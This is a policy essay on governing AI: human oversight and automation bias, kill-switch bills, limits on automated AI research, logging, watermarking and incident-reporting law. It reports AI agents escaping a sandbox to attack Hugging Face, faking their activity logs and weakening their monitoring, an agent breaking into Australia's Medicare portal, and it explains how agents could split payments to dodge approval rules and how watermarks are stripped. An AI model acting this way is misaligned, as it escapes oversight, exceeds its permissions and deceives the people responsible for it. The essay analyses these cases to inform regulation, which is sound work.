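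The reviewers overturn 40 percent of the wrong decisions and 2 percent of the right ones, so they are 20 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Because there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, review reduces errors only if that ratio is above 19. These reviewers therefore reduce errors only slightly.

A more accurate AI makes it harder for reviewers to reduce errors. If the office bought a better system that got only 200 claims wrong, the same reviewers would correct 80 of them but wrongly change 196 of the 9,800 correct decisions. Errors would rise from 200 to 316. The office would make fewer errors without the reviewers, unless they became much more careful about when to overrule the system.

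A second person could check every decision that the first reviewer wants to overturn, which would add only 390 checks, or 39 hours. If the second reviewer had the same skill and judged independently, they would confirm about 80 of the 200 good corrections and only 4 of the 190 bad ones, leaving 424 errors. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a case that misleads one reviewer may well mislead another. Green lists supervisor approval of overrides among the measures that agencies already use and that researchers should test.

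Counting errors also gives them all the same weight. If the reviewers mostly restored benefits to people whom the AI had wrongly refused, and mostly erred by paying people who didn't qualify, many voters would think the 1,000 hours worthwhile. In the reverse case, 190 households would lose money they were owed so that the office could stop 200 overpayments.

### What the experiments found

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised the discretion of the person in charge, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. Green compared these policies with published research and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight that the policies prescribe.

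Some research on human oversight comes from real workplaces. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often disagree with software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but they tend to do so by detaining people it recommended releasing. The results were more encouraging in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

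Green's review predates today's language models, but newer experiments have had broadly similar results. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported on one in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, and did so about 55 percent of the time.

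The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. If a system lets reviewers accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it, they will probably accept more recommendations than they should.

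Professionals who know the work and care about the result may be better overseers than many laboratory experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field.

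A trial with pathologists partly supports this. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 readings that pathologists made with AI help. A pathologist did worse by adopting a wrong answer from the AI in only 12 of them, or 0.2 percent. However, the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so pathologists did worse in a tenth of the cases where it was wrong. With a less accurate model, the same pathologists could have made many more errors.

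Language models can be more persuasive because they give reasons and sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions first alone and then with a model's help, giving 736 answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors resisted 92 percent of the model's incorrect recommendations when no citation seemed to support them, but only 35 percent when one did. The doctors themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have rated the sources more favorably because they already found the answer convincing. Even so, the gap gives regulators reason to question whether explanations are the remedy for automation bias.

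The study shows that doctors do better with the model than without it, which is a good reason to give them one. To find out whether oversight works, researchers also have to test whether the doctor and the model together do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials that allow this comparison. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but again the doctor and the AI together weren't automatically better than the AI alone. These trials used test cases, which gave doctors fewer chances to add something than they would have on a real ward, where they can examine the patient or notice that the notes belong to somebody else.

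### A reviewer to blame

Accuracy is one reason to want a person in charge. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, argues that human oversight can also bring empathy into a decision and provide someone to hold accountable, since an AI system has no liability of its own. For example, a welfare officer can listen to a claimant who missed a deadline because they were in hospital. But the person held accountable may have had very little control over what went wrong.

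Green regards this as one of the two main flaws of oversight policies. Senior managers choose the software, decide what it is for and set the workload, but the employee at the end of the process gets the blame. Managers and vendors can advertise the system as more accurate than people and then, after a mistake, point out that a person was supposed to check it. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

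In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, but still blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

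Careful officers can't do much to correct a system that bad. Of every 100 matches, 96 would be false and 4 true. An officer who caught 90 percent of the false ones, far more than the reviewers in the welfare office did, would still be left with about 10 false matches and 4 true ones. The detective could have investigated more thoroughly, as Green accepts, but the people who bought the system and kept using it made the more important mistake.

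South Korea's rule on publishing supervisors' names could make this problem worse. The rule usefully gives an applicant or patient somebody to contact, but it also identifies someone for the public to blame. The EU's approach is better in this respect because Article 26 puts the duty on the organisation. An employer that gave its reviewers no training or authority would be in breach, even if one of them had approved the decision.

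### Making oversight work

Defenders of oversight can reply that most of these failures come from carrying it out badly. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, train them properly and not use them as a fallback when a system fails. Reviewers also need to know that disagreeing with the software won't count against them in their appraisals. Another promising measure is to have them write down a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes longer, which is a drawback for some organisations because they bought the AI to save time on decisions.

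An organisation also needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. The welfare office could add 100 claims with known errors to the reviewers' normal work, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray screening. If the reviewers caught 40, the office would know their catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. A senior team could re-examine all 390 decisions the reviewers overturned to find out how often they had overturned a correct one. Both checks would take little time compared with 1,000 hours of review.

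Human oversight works only if somebody can establish the right answer. An overseer can check a benefit claim against rules, but nobody knows how a rejected job applicant would have performed. Laux and Ruschemeier add that people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair, and that it isn't clear whether an overseer must accept the provider's view of fairness. They conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only practical way to prove in a legal case that automation bias affected a decision.

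A more demanding response is to require proof before deployment that human oversight works. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposes testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm. Green would make a government agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency couldn't start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

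Critics could fairly object that this would be slow, and that nobody demands such proof from the overworked officials the software would assist. A small council might struggle to pay for a trial. But a trial needn't be elaborate. For three months, the welfare office could have the AI assess each claim while staff decided without seeing its answer. A second group of staff could then review the AI's answers. By checking a sample of claims thoroughly, the office could compare the error rates of staff alone, the AI alone and the two together. Articles 14 and 26 don't require such a trial. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, refers to a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, which would be a sensible place to set out how to run one.

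## Human control over agents and automated AI research

A welfare officer reviewing a benefit claim accepts or changes a single decision. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. In the worst of UK AISI's nineteen events, the steps included opening an account, writing to a stranger and proposing a change to some code. Each is an ordinary act, but together they amounted to an attempt to plant malicious code, which a reviewer approving them one by one could easily have missed.

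Agents are also fast, and companies can run many at once. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July at about a thousand. If each took one action every ten seconds (an invented pace), they would take 360,000 actions an hour. A person who spent a minute on each action could check 60 an hour, so reviewing everything would take 6,000 people working at once.

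Agents' mistakes can do more harm when the agents help to build the next model. A wrong benefit decision harms one household, but a flaw in training code can spread to every copy of the new model and to the models it later helps to build. Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a small non-profit, compares the people in a fully automated laboratory to a company's board of directors, since they would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was going on.

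### Approval for critical actions

India's non-binding AI governance guidelines of 2025 propose that people approve only an agent's critical actions. If one action in a thousand is critical, a thousand agents that each act every ten seconds would generate 360 approval requests an hour, and six reviewers could spend a minute on each.

It is hard to decide which actions are critical enough to require human approval. Spending money, deleting data, publishing code and changing who has access to a system are obvious candidates. An agent could evade a rule requiring human approval for payments above $1,000 by making 20 payments of $600, so the rule also needs a limit on total spending. Enforcing the rule in software, for example by withholding a password until someone approves the action, also helps because an agent can ignore a written instruction. These measures don't eliminate automation bias,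 which is likely to affect a reviewer who handles 60 requests an hour.

### The power to switch a model off

Approval can fail, so several governments also want a way to stop an agent that is already running. The New South Wales government's AI assessment framework, which agencies in the Australian state use for their own projects, includes shutdown tests and limits on self-replication. The limits help make shutdown effective, since an operator can stop only the copies it knows about. A useful test would interrupt an agent halfway through a long task and measure how long it keeps acting. Testers would then search for anything that could restart it, such as a scheduled program or a copy on a rented server.

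California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and modified versions of them. CSIS calls this "kill switch" one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and found in June 2026 that none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a federal version of the requirement on 23 July, and on 7 December California legislators announced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

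The federal bill was still in committee in late November. Its text, in U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for the largest developers. They would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

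- unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- a model concealing what it can do or has done from a monitoring system;
- a model pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The last two items usefully let the Secretary act before anyone dies, but they are very broad. An agent that cheats on a routine programming job is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and developers would have to report every such case within 15 days. The department might struggle to find the serious reports among the trivial ones.

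A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. Developers had no comparable procedure when the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. A company that earns $10 billion a year from its models takes in about $27 million a day, so the penalty could equal most of that revenue.

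Shutting down a widely used model can cause harm. If the California company switched off the model inside the triage tool, the hospital in Lyon would lose the tool's rankings in the middle of a shift. The bill therefore directs the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

### Gaps in the kill switch bill

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that made it topical. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The timing may explain the gap, since the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July and OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

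The government could respond that the exemption did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and an agent that is breaking into another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exemption still applied.

The bill also leaves unclear which models it covers. It applies only to developers that offer their technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast takes this to exclude unreleased systems. But the condition applies to the company, so a developer that qualifies through an older product may also be covered for its newer models. On the narrower reading, even a released model would be exempt in its first year, because it would have no earlier revenue. The department could settle the question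 in its first set of rules, since the bill directs it to update these definitions.

Under the most damaging clause, near the end, a "technical defect" doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The failure of a shutdown system during an emergency would arguably qualify, so the company could avoid any penalty by repairing the system a few weeks later.

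### How much happens before the stop

OpenAI has built a central system, without being legally required to, that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The table shows how many actions the thousand agents from the earlier example could take uninterrupted in that time and in two longer intervals.

| Interval | Length | Actions |
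|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's halt order to the stop | Up to 35 seconds | 3,500 |
| From UK AISI's security alert in July 2026 to the end of every run | Up to 1 hour | 360,000 |
| From learning of an incident to the reporting deadline in the kill switch bill | 15 days | 129.6 million |

The last row is a worst case, since most developers would stop the agents themselves long before filing a report. But it shows that a government could do little with its power to order a shutdown if it first heard of an incident two weeks late.

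A fast switch also helps only after somebody notices the problem. If staff take an hour to notice, the agents will have taken 360,000 actions before anyone gives the order to halt. Cutting the halt time from 35 seconds to 5 would then prevent 3,000 of the 363,500 actions, less than 1 percent. Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, which makes detection slower and harder to predict. Regulators should therefore use unannounced drills to measure the time from the first unauthorised action to the halt.

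### Limits on automated AI research

A company may be able to shut down its AI agents reliably and still lose track of what they are building. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems develop better AI systems, which develop better ones in turn. The best evidence of how close recursive self-improvement is comes from METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

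Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Kokotajlo guesses there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Both forecasters are deeply worried about the technology, and research could still hit an unforeseen bottleneck. But a doubling of the pace is already a large change, and legislators can't count on having several years to respond.

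The SAFE AI Act draft is the first federal proposal to address the problem directly. It would let CAISI require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into building a model. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would allow but not require CAISI to set these limits, and its 18-month delay may apply to them too.

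California's bill SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would move much faster. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two limits that would begin on 1 April 2027. They would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

The first limit caps the share of a developer's computing power that can go to frontier research. If the cap were 50 percent (an invented figure), a company with a million chips could use 500,000 for research. It could double that by buying another million chips, provided it used half of them for something else, such as serving customers. Such a cap therefore slows a company only while it can't expand the rest of its business.

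The second limit is a waiting period. For a set time after last changing a model's parameters, a developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research. Every change would restart the waiting period, so a developer that updated a model weekly could never use it for this research if the period were longer than a week. The developer would have to freeze a version, which would give testers a fixed version to test, something they rarely have now.

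Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of SB 27's co-sponsors, support the bill because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development. Mowshowitz also endorses it, but a year ago he would not have endorsed a bill like this because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. That fear is still reasonable, since the bill would let the government decide how the limits change over time. A third California bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium, which KTVU describes as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI.

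Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version of the waiting period, which it could drop at any time. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* commits the company, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Older models can keep working in the meantime, so Anthropic loses only two weeks of the new model's advantage over them, which is a small sacrifice. Two weeks is long enough to catch an obvious problem but probably not a subtle one. The legislation that Amodei proposes would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

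Any of these limits would be hard to enforce across borders. A state can enforce rules on releases against any company that wants to sell there, but a developer could avoid limits on research by moving the work to a data centre in another country and still sell the finished model in that state. Limits also slow useful work, including research on making AI safer. SB 27's exception for safety and security reduces this delay but leads to disputes over which experiments qualify, because much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable.

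### What leaders have said about human control

International agreement would reduce the incentive to move research abroad. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

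The compact is so far one government's proposal and does not bind anyone, including Britain. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so British developers have no new duty while the talks go on. Even a G20 agreement would probably be a political commitment, which each country would have to turn into law.

The United States and China have made similar statements, with even less in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made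 with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

These accounts are compatible, but the commitments they describe differ greatly in breadth. A rule about military decisions would not apply to an AI company that automates its research. Neither government has explained what would count as losing control, so neither could easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

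### What a regulator could measure

"Meaningful" control needs a definition that somebody can check. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June 2026 that metrics for self-improvement and loss of control did not yet exist. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a proposal summarised by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would begin to address this. It would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their AI-driven research no person had reviewed, and how they had determined this. It would also require federal pre-release testing to cover a model's ability to do AI research by itself.

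The share of work that people review is a natural measure of oversight, but a company can keep it high by reviewing faster. Suppose a laboratory's 200 researchers each spend two hours a day checking changes that agents propose to its code. With 4,000 changes a day, they have six minutes for each. If the agents' output doubles every six months and the staff stays the same size, there will be 64,000 changes a day after two years. The laboratory could still truthfully report that people had reviewed every change, even though they had only about 22 seconds for each.

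The laboratory could instead keep spending six minutes on each change and check a random 4,000 of the 64,000. If ten of the changes contained sabotage, the sample would include at least one of them about 48 percent of the time, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Concentrating on the riskiest changes would improve those odds, as would using other AI systems to pick them out, but the laboratory would then depend on AI to decide which changes people review. A regulator should therefore ask for the time spent on each change as well as the share reviewed, and should plant flawed changes to find out how many the staff catch.

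Limits on how fast capabilities grow may be easier to check than they sound. Errors in the human completion times could make METR's time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but much of that error would affect an old model and its successor alike, so it would cancel out when CAISI compared them. Limiting time horizons to one doubling every six months would therefore be more practical than setting a fixed ceiling, such as 100 hours. Developers would have an incentive to test a new model half-heartedly so that it seemed less capable, which is a good reason for CAISI to run the tests itself. CAISI could also limit inputs such as chips, which are easier to count, though researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of chips.

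A more direct test would take account of Kokotajlo's worry about AI-written explanations. An evaluator inside the company could pick 20 important changes from the past month and ask the people responsible to explain, without help from an AI, what each one did and why they had accepted it. If they could explain only five, the company would struggle to call its oversight meaningful, however many changes its staff had approved.

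## Tracing models, outputs and incidents

After the patient's death in the triage example, an investigator needs records to find out what the nurse saw, which version of the Munich firm's software produced the ranking, which version of the California company's model that software used, and whether anyone had noticed the fault before. Documentation, logs and registers can each supply part of this information. Labels help trace text and images that have been shared far from the system that made them.

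### Documentation

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the California company to write technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's design and size, how the company trained and tested it, and where the data came from. The company keeps this documentation and must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Firms that build on the model get a shorter version, which explains what the model can and can't do and how to connect it to other software. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to answer these firms' requests for information within 14 days. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

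The hospital, further down the chain, will get instructions for the triage tool from the Munich firm but has no right to the model's documentation. A doctor who suspects the model is at fault would have to ask the Munich firm, which itself has only the shorter package.

This chain can break even when everyone follows the rules. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model overnight and keep the same name. If the Munich firm tested its tool in March and the model changed in May, the March results may provide little information about a ranking made in June. The firm could protect itself with a contract that fixes a dated version and requires notice before the developer retires it.

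Models with open weights are harder to track. The Act exempts free and open-source models from both documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. Anyone can copy such a model, train it further and publish it under a new name, and others can do the same with the new version. The original developer may not know about these later versions, and the last firm in the chain may not know which models its own was built from.

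### Logs

Logs supplement the documentation of a system's intended behaviour by recording what it did. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and authorities can demand them. Like the other high-risk duties, these don't apply yet.

The Act requires logs for remote biometric identification systems to record when each use started and ended, which database was searched, which image produced a match and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act sets out what the logs are for but not what they must contain. The triage tool's log could therefore include the time, the patient and the ranking but leave out the model version. An investigator who wanted to repeat the ranking would also need the model's settings and the exact notes it was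 given. They would still have to run the model many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

Six months is also short for harms that emerge slowly. A job applicant rejected in January might learn in September that the software had marked down people of their age. By then, the employer could lawfully have deleted logs the applicant might need as evidence in court. Keeping all logs for longer would increase the risk to privacy, since a triage log, for example, is full of medical information. Regulators could instead require companies to keep version numbers and settings for years and personal data for months.

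None of this applies to an agent working inside a developer's laboratory, because the logging duty covers high-risk systems, not models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers retain activity logs and information about the tools an agent used, among other records, and give them to investigators on request.

Agents can also tamper with the evidence. In the attack on Hugging Face, they faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local's account of METR's investigation. Developers should therefore store logs where the agent can't write to them. Developers also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to explain its actions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. A record of the commands an agent ran and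 the servers it contacted is more dependable if the agent can't edit it.

### Registers

A register helps an investigator find out who is responsible for a system and where else it is in use. The EU is setting up a database for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Before selling the triage tool, the Munich firm will have to enter its name, the tool's name and purpose, a short description of how it works, and the countries where it is available. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only authorities can see.

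The required entries don't include the general-purpose model a system is built on. If the California company discovered a dangerous flaw in its model, regulators couldn't search the database for every hospital tool that uses it. They would have to ask the company for a list of its customers, and then ask those customers for theirs. China's system is better in this respect, because an app built on a filed model must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

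The Commission's list of systemic-risk models doesn't connect them to products. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a registry, but Congress hasn't enacted it. A register that recorded only a model's name would miss changes the developer didn't announce. It would need a new entry, or at least a new version number, each time the developer changed the model enough to affect its behaviour.

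### Labels on AI-made content

China, the EU and India all require labels on content made with AI, but their labels carry different amounts of information.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label names the company that provided the service and gives the content a reference number. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for it and warn viewers when they find it. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

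Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires companies to mark AI output in a way that software can detect. The mark must show that AI made or altered the content, but it doesn't have to identify which company's AI was used. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally also disclose that the content was made or altered by AI.

India's amended internet rules, in force since February 2026, require AI-made content to carry a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large platforms must also ask users whether their uploads are AI-made and check the answers.

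A reference number lets a company that has kept its logs connect a video to the account that made it. This would help police trace a fraudster who cloned somebody's voice, but a government could also use it to trace a person who made a satirical video of its leader. The EU's mark is less useful to investigators but safer for anonymous speech.

Metadata is easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it. A *watermark* is harder to remove because it is part of the content itself. One common design for text works through the choice of words. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the preceding text to sort the vocabulary at random into two halves, "green" and "red", and nudges the model towards green. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the sorting rule can count the green tokens. If *g* of *T* tokens are green, it calculates

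z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Ordinary text should be about half green, with a z near zero. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts. If somebody rewrites the passage and only 110 of its 200 tokens are green, z falls to 1.4, which ordinary text reaches about one time in 13. At that 55 percent rate, the detector would need about 1,800 tokens, nine times the original length, for z to reach 4.2 again.

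In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) measured how paraphrasing affects watermark detection. After people had thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed an average of 800 tokens (roughly 600 words) to recognise the watermark at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A watermark could therefore still be detected in a paraphrased essay, but usually not in a paraphrased social media post.

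Image watermarks can be fragile. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to watermarked pictures and had an AI model reconstruct them. This removed 93 to 99 percent of the watermarks made with one particularly tough method, while older attacks removed at most 3 percent.

Users of open-weight models can avoid the watermark without an attack. The program that nudges the model towards green words usually runs alongside the model, so anyone with their own copy can leave the program out. Labels will therefore catch careless users and most ordinary content, but a missing label is poor evidence that a person made something.

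### Testing where a model came from

Researchers have had more success tracing models than tracing their output. Training starts from random numbers, and later fine-tuning usually changes the model only slightly. A fine-tuned model therefore stays much closer to its parent than two unrelated models are to each other.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They repeatedly shuffled the order of one model's internal units, which doesn't affect what the model does, and compared each shuffled copy with the second model. If the two models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than the shuffled ones. The chance of an unrelated model's original order matching better than all of 999 shuffled copies is one in 1,000.

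One test compared 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. It still worked after extensive fine-tuning. Deliberately rearranging a model could defeat it, so a second test was built that withstood such changes and even the retraining of individual layers from scratch.

This test gives regulators a good way to settle whether a renamed model descends from a known one. But the tester needs the parameters of both models, so a regulator would have to obtain them from any company that keeps its model private. The test also looks for a shared starting point, so it could miss a model that a company trained from scratch by distillation.

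### What counts as an incident

Records are useful only if someone knows there is something to investigate. Incident-reporting laws require developers to disclose incidents, but most set a high threshold for what must be reported.

California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and the California State Assembly's analysis of the law lists four types. Three involve actual harm: someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury; a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm; or a developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt or killed. The fourth, which doesn't require an injury, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

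The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first big test of this definition. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, and Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was because nobody was hurt and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

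The second reason is weaker than the first. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so agents that falsified their own logs arguably did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out deception. The state would still have had to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't explain how to measure that.

Cal OES has defended the threshold by saying the law isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair aim, but a mass escape by AI agents is hardly a routine security problem. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026).

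The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, covering not only deaths and serious harm to health but also serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying itself out of its developer's systems.

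### Who must hear, and how soon

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code specifies the deadlines in days. The SB 53 deadlines below are from Counsel Stack's copy of the law. Illinois has also enacted incident-reporting rules, as AEI notes.

| Rule | Incident | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
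| SB 53 (law, in force) | Critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| RAISE Act (law, from 1 January 2027) | Safety incident | New York State | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened |
| EU Code (voluntary way of meeting a binding duty) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
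| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | AI Office | 10 days |
| EU Code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines apply to the first report, when a developer may know very little. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

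California requires less in an incident report, which has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the developer was using the model internally. These requirements don't include identifying the model version or preserving logs, so Cal OES could learn of an incident and still be unable to trace it. Ziosi and co-authors list getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

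The public will learn even less, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and, from 2027, Cal OES will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. There are good reasons to keep the details of an unrepaired security flaw secret, but the summary could be empty even after a year of serious incidents if they all fall below the threshold.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

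OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

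OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

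The table sets out what four regimes would have required, treating 12 August as the day OpenAI discovered the breach.

| Regime | Would OpenAI have had to report? | To whom | Deadline, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not: no injury or catastrophe, and no reported deception of OpenAI | Cal OES | 27 August |
| RAISE Act | No, since it wasn't yet in effect | New York State | 15 August |
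| EU Code | Arguably, if the breach counts as serious and the model was on the EU market | AI Office | 17 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Arguably, since the agent pursued an unintended goal, unless it was in structured testing | US Department of Homeland Security | 27 August |

None of the four would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, the one body that could repair the portal. A report to California might never have reached it. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. Data breach laws don't fill this gap, because they typically require the hacked organisation to report the breach, and Services Australia didn't know it had been hacked. Developers should have to notify the owner of any system their agents break into, wherever it is, as well as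 their own regulator.

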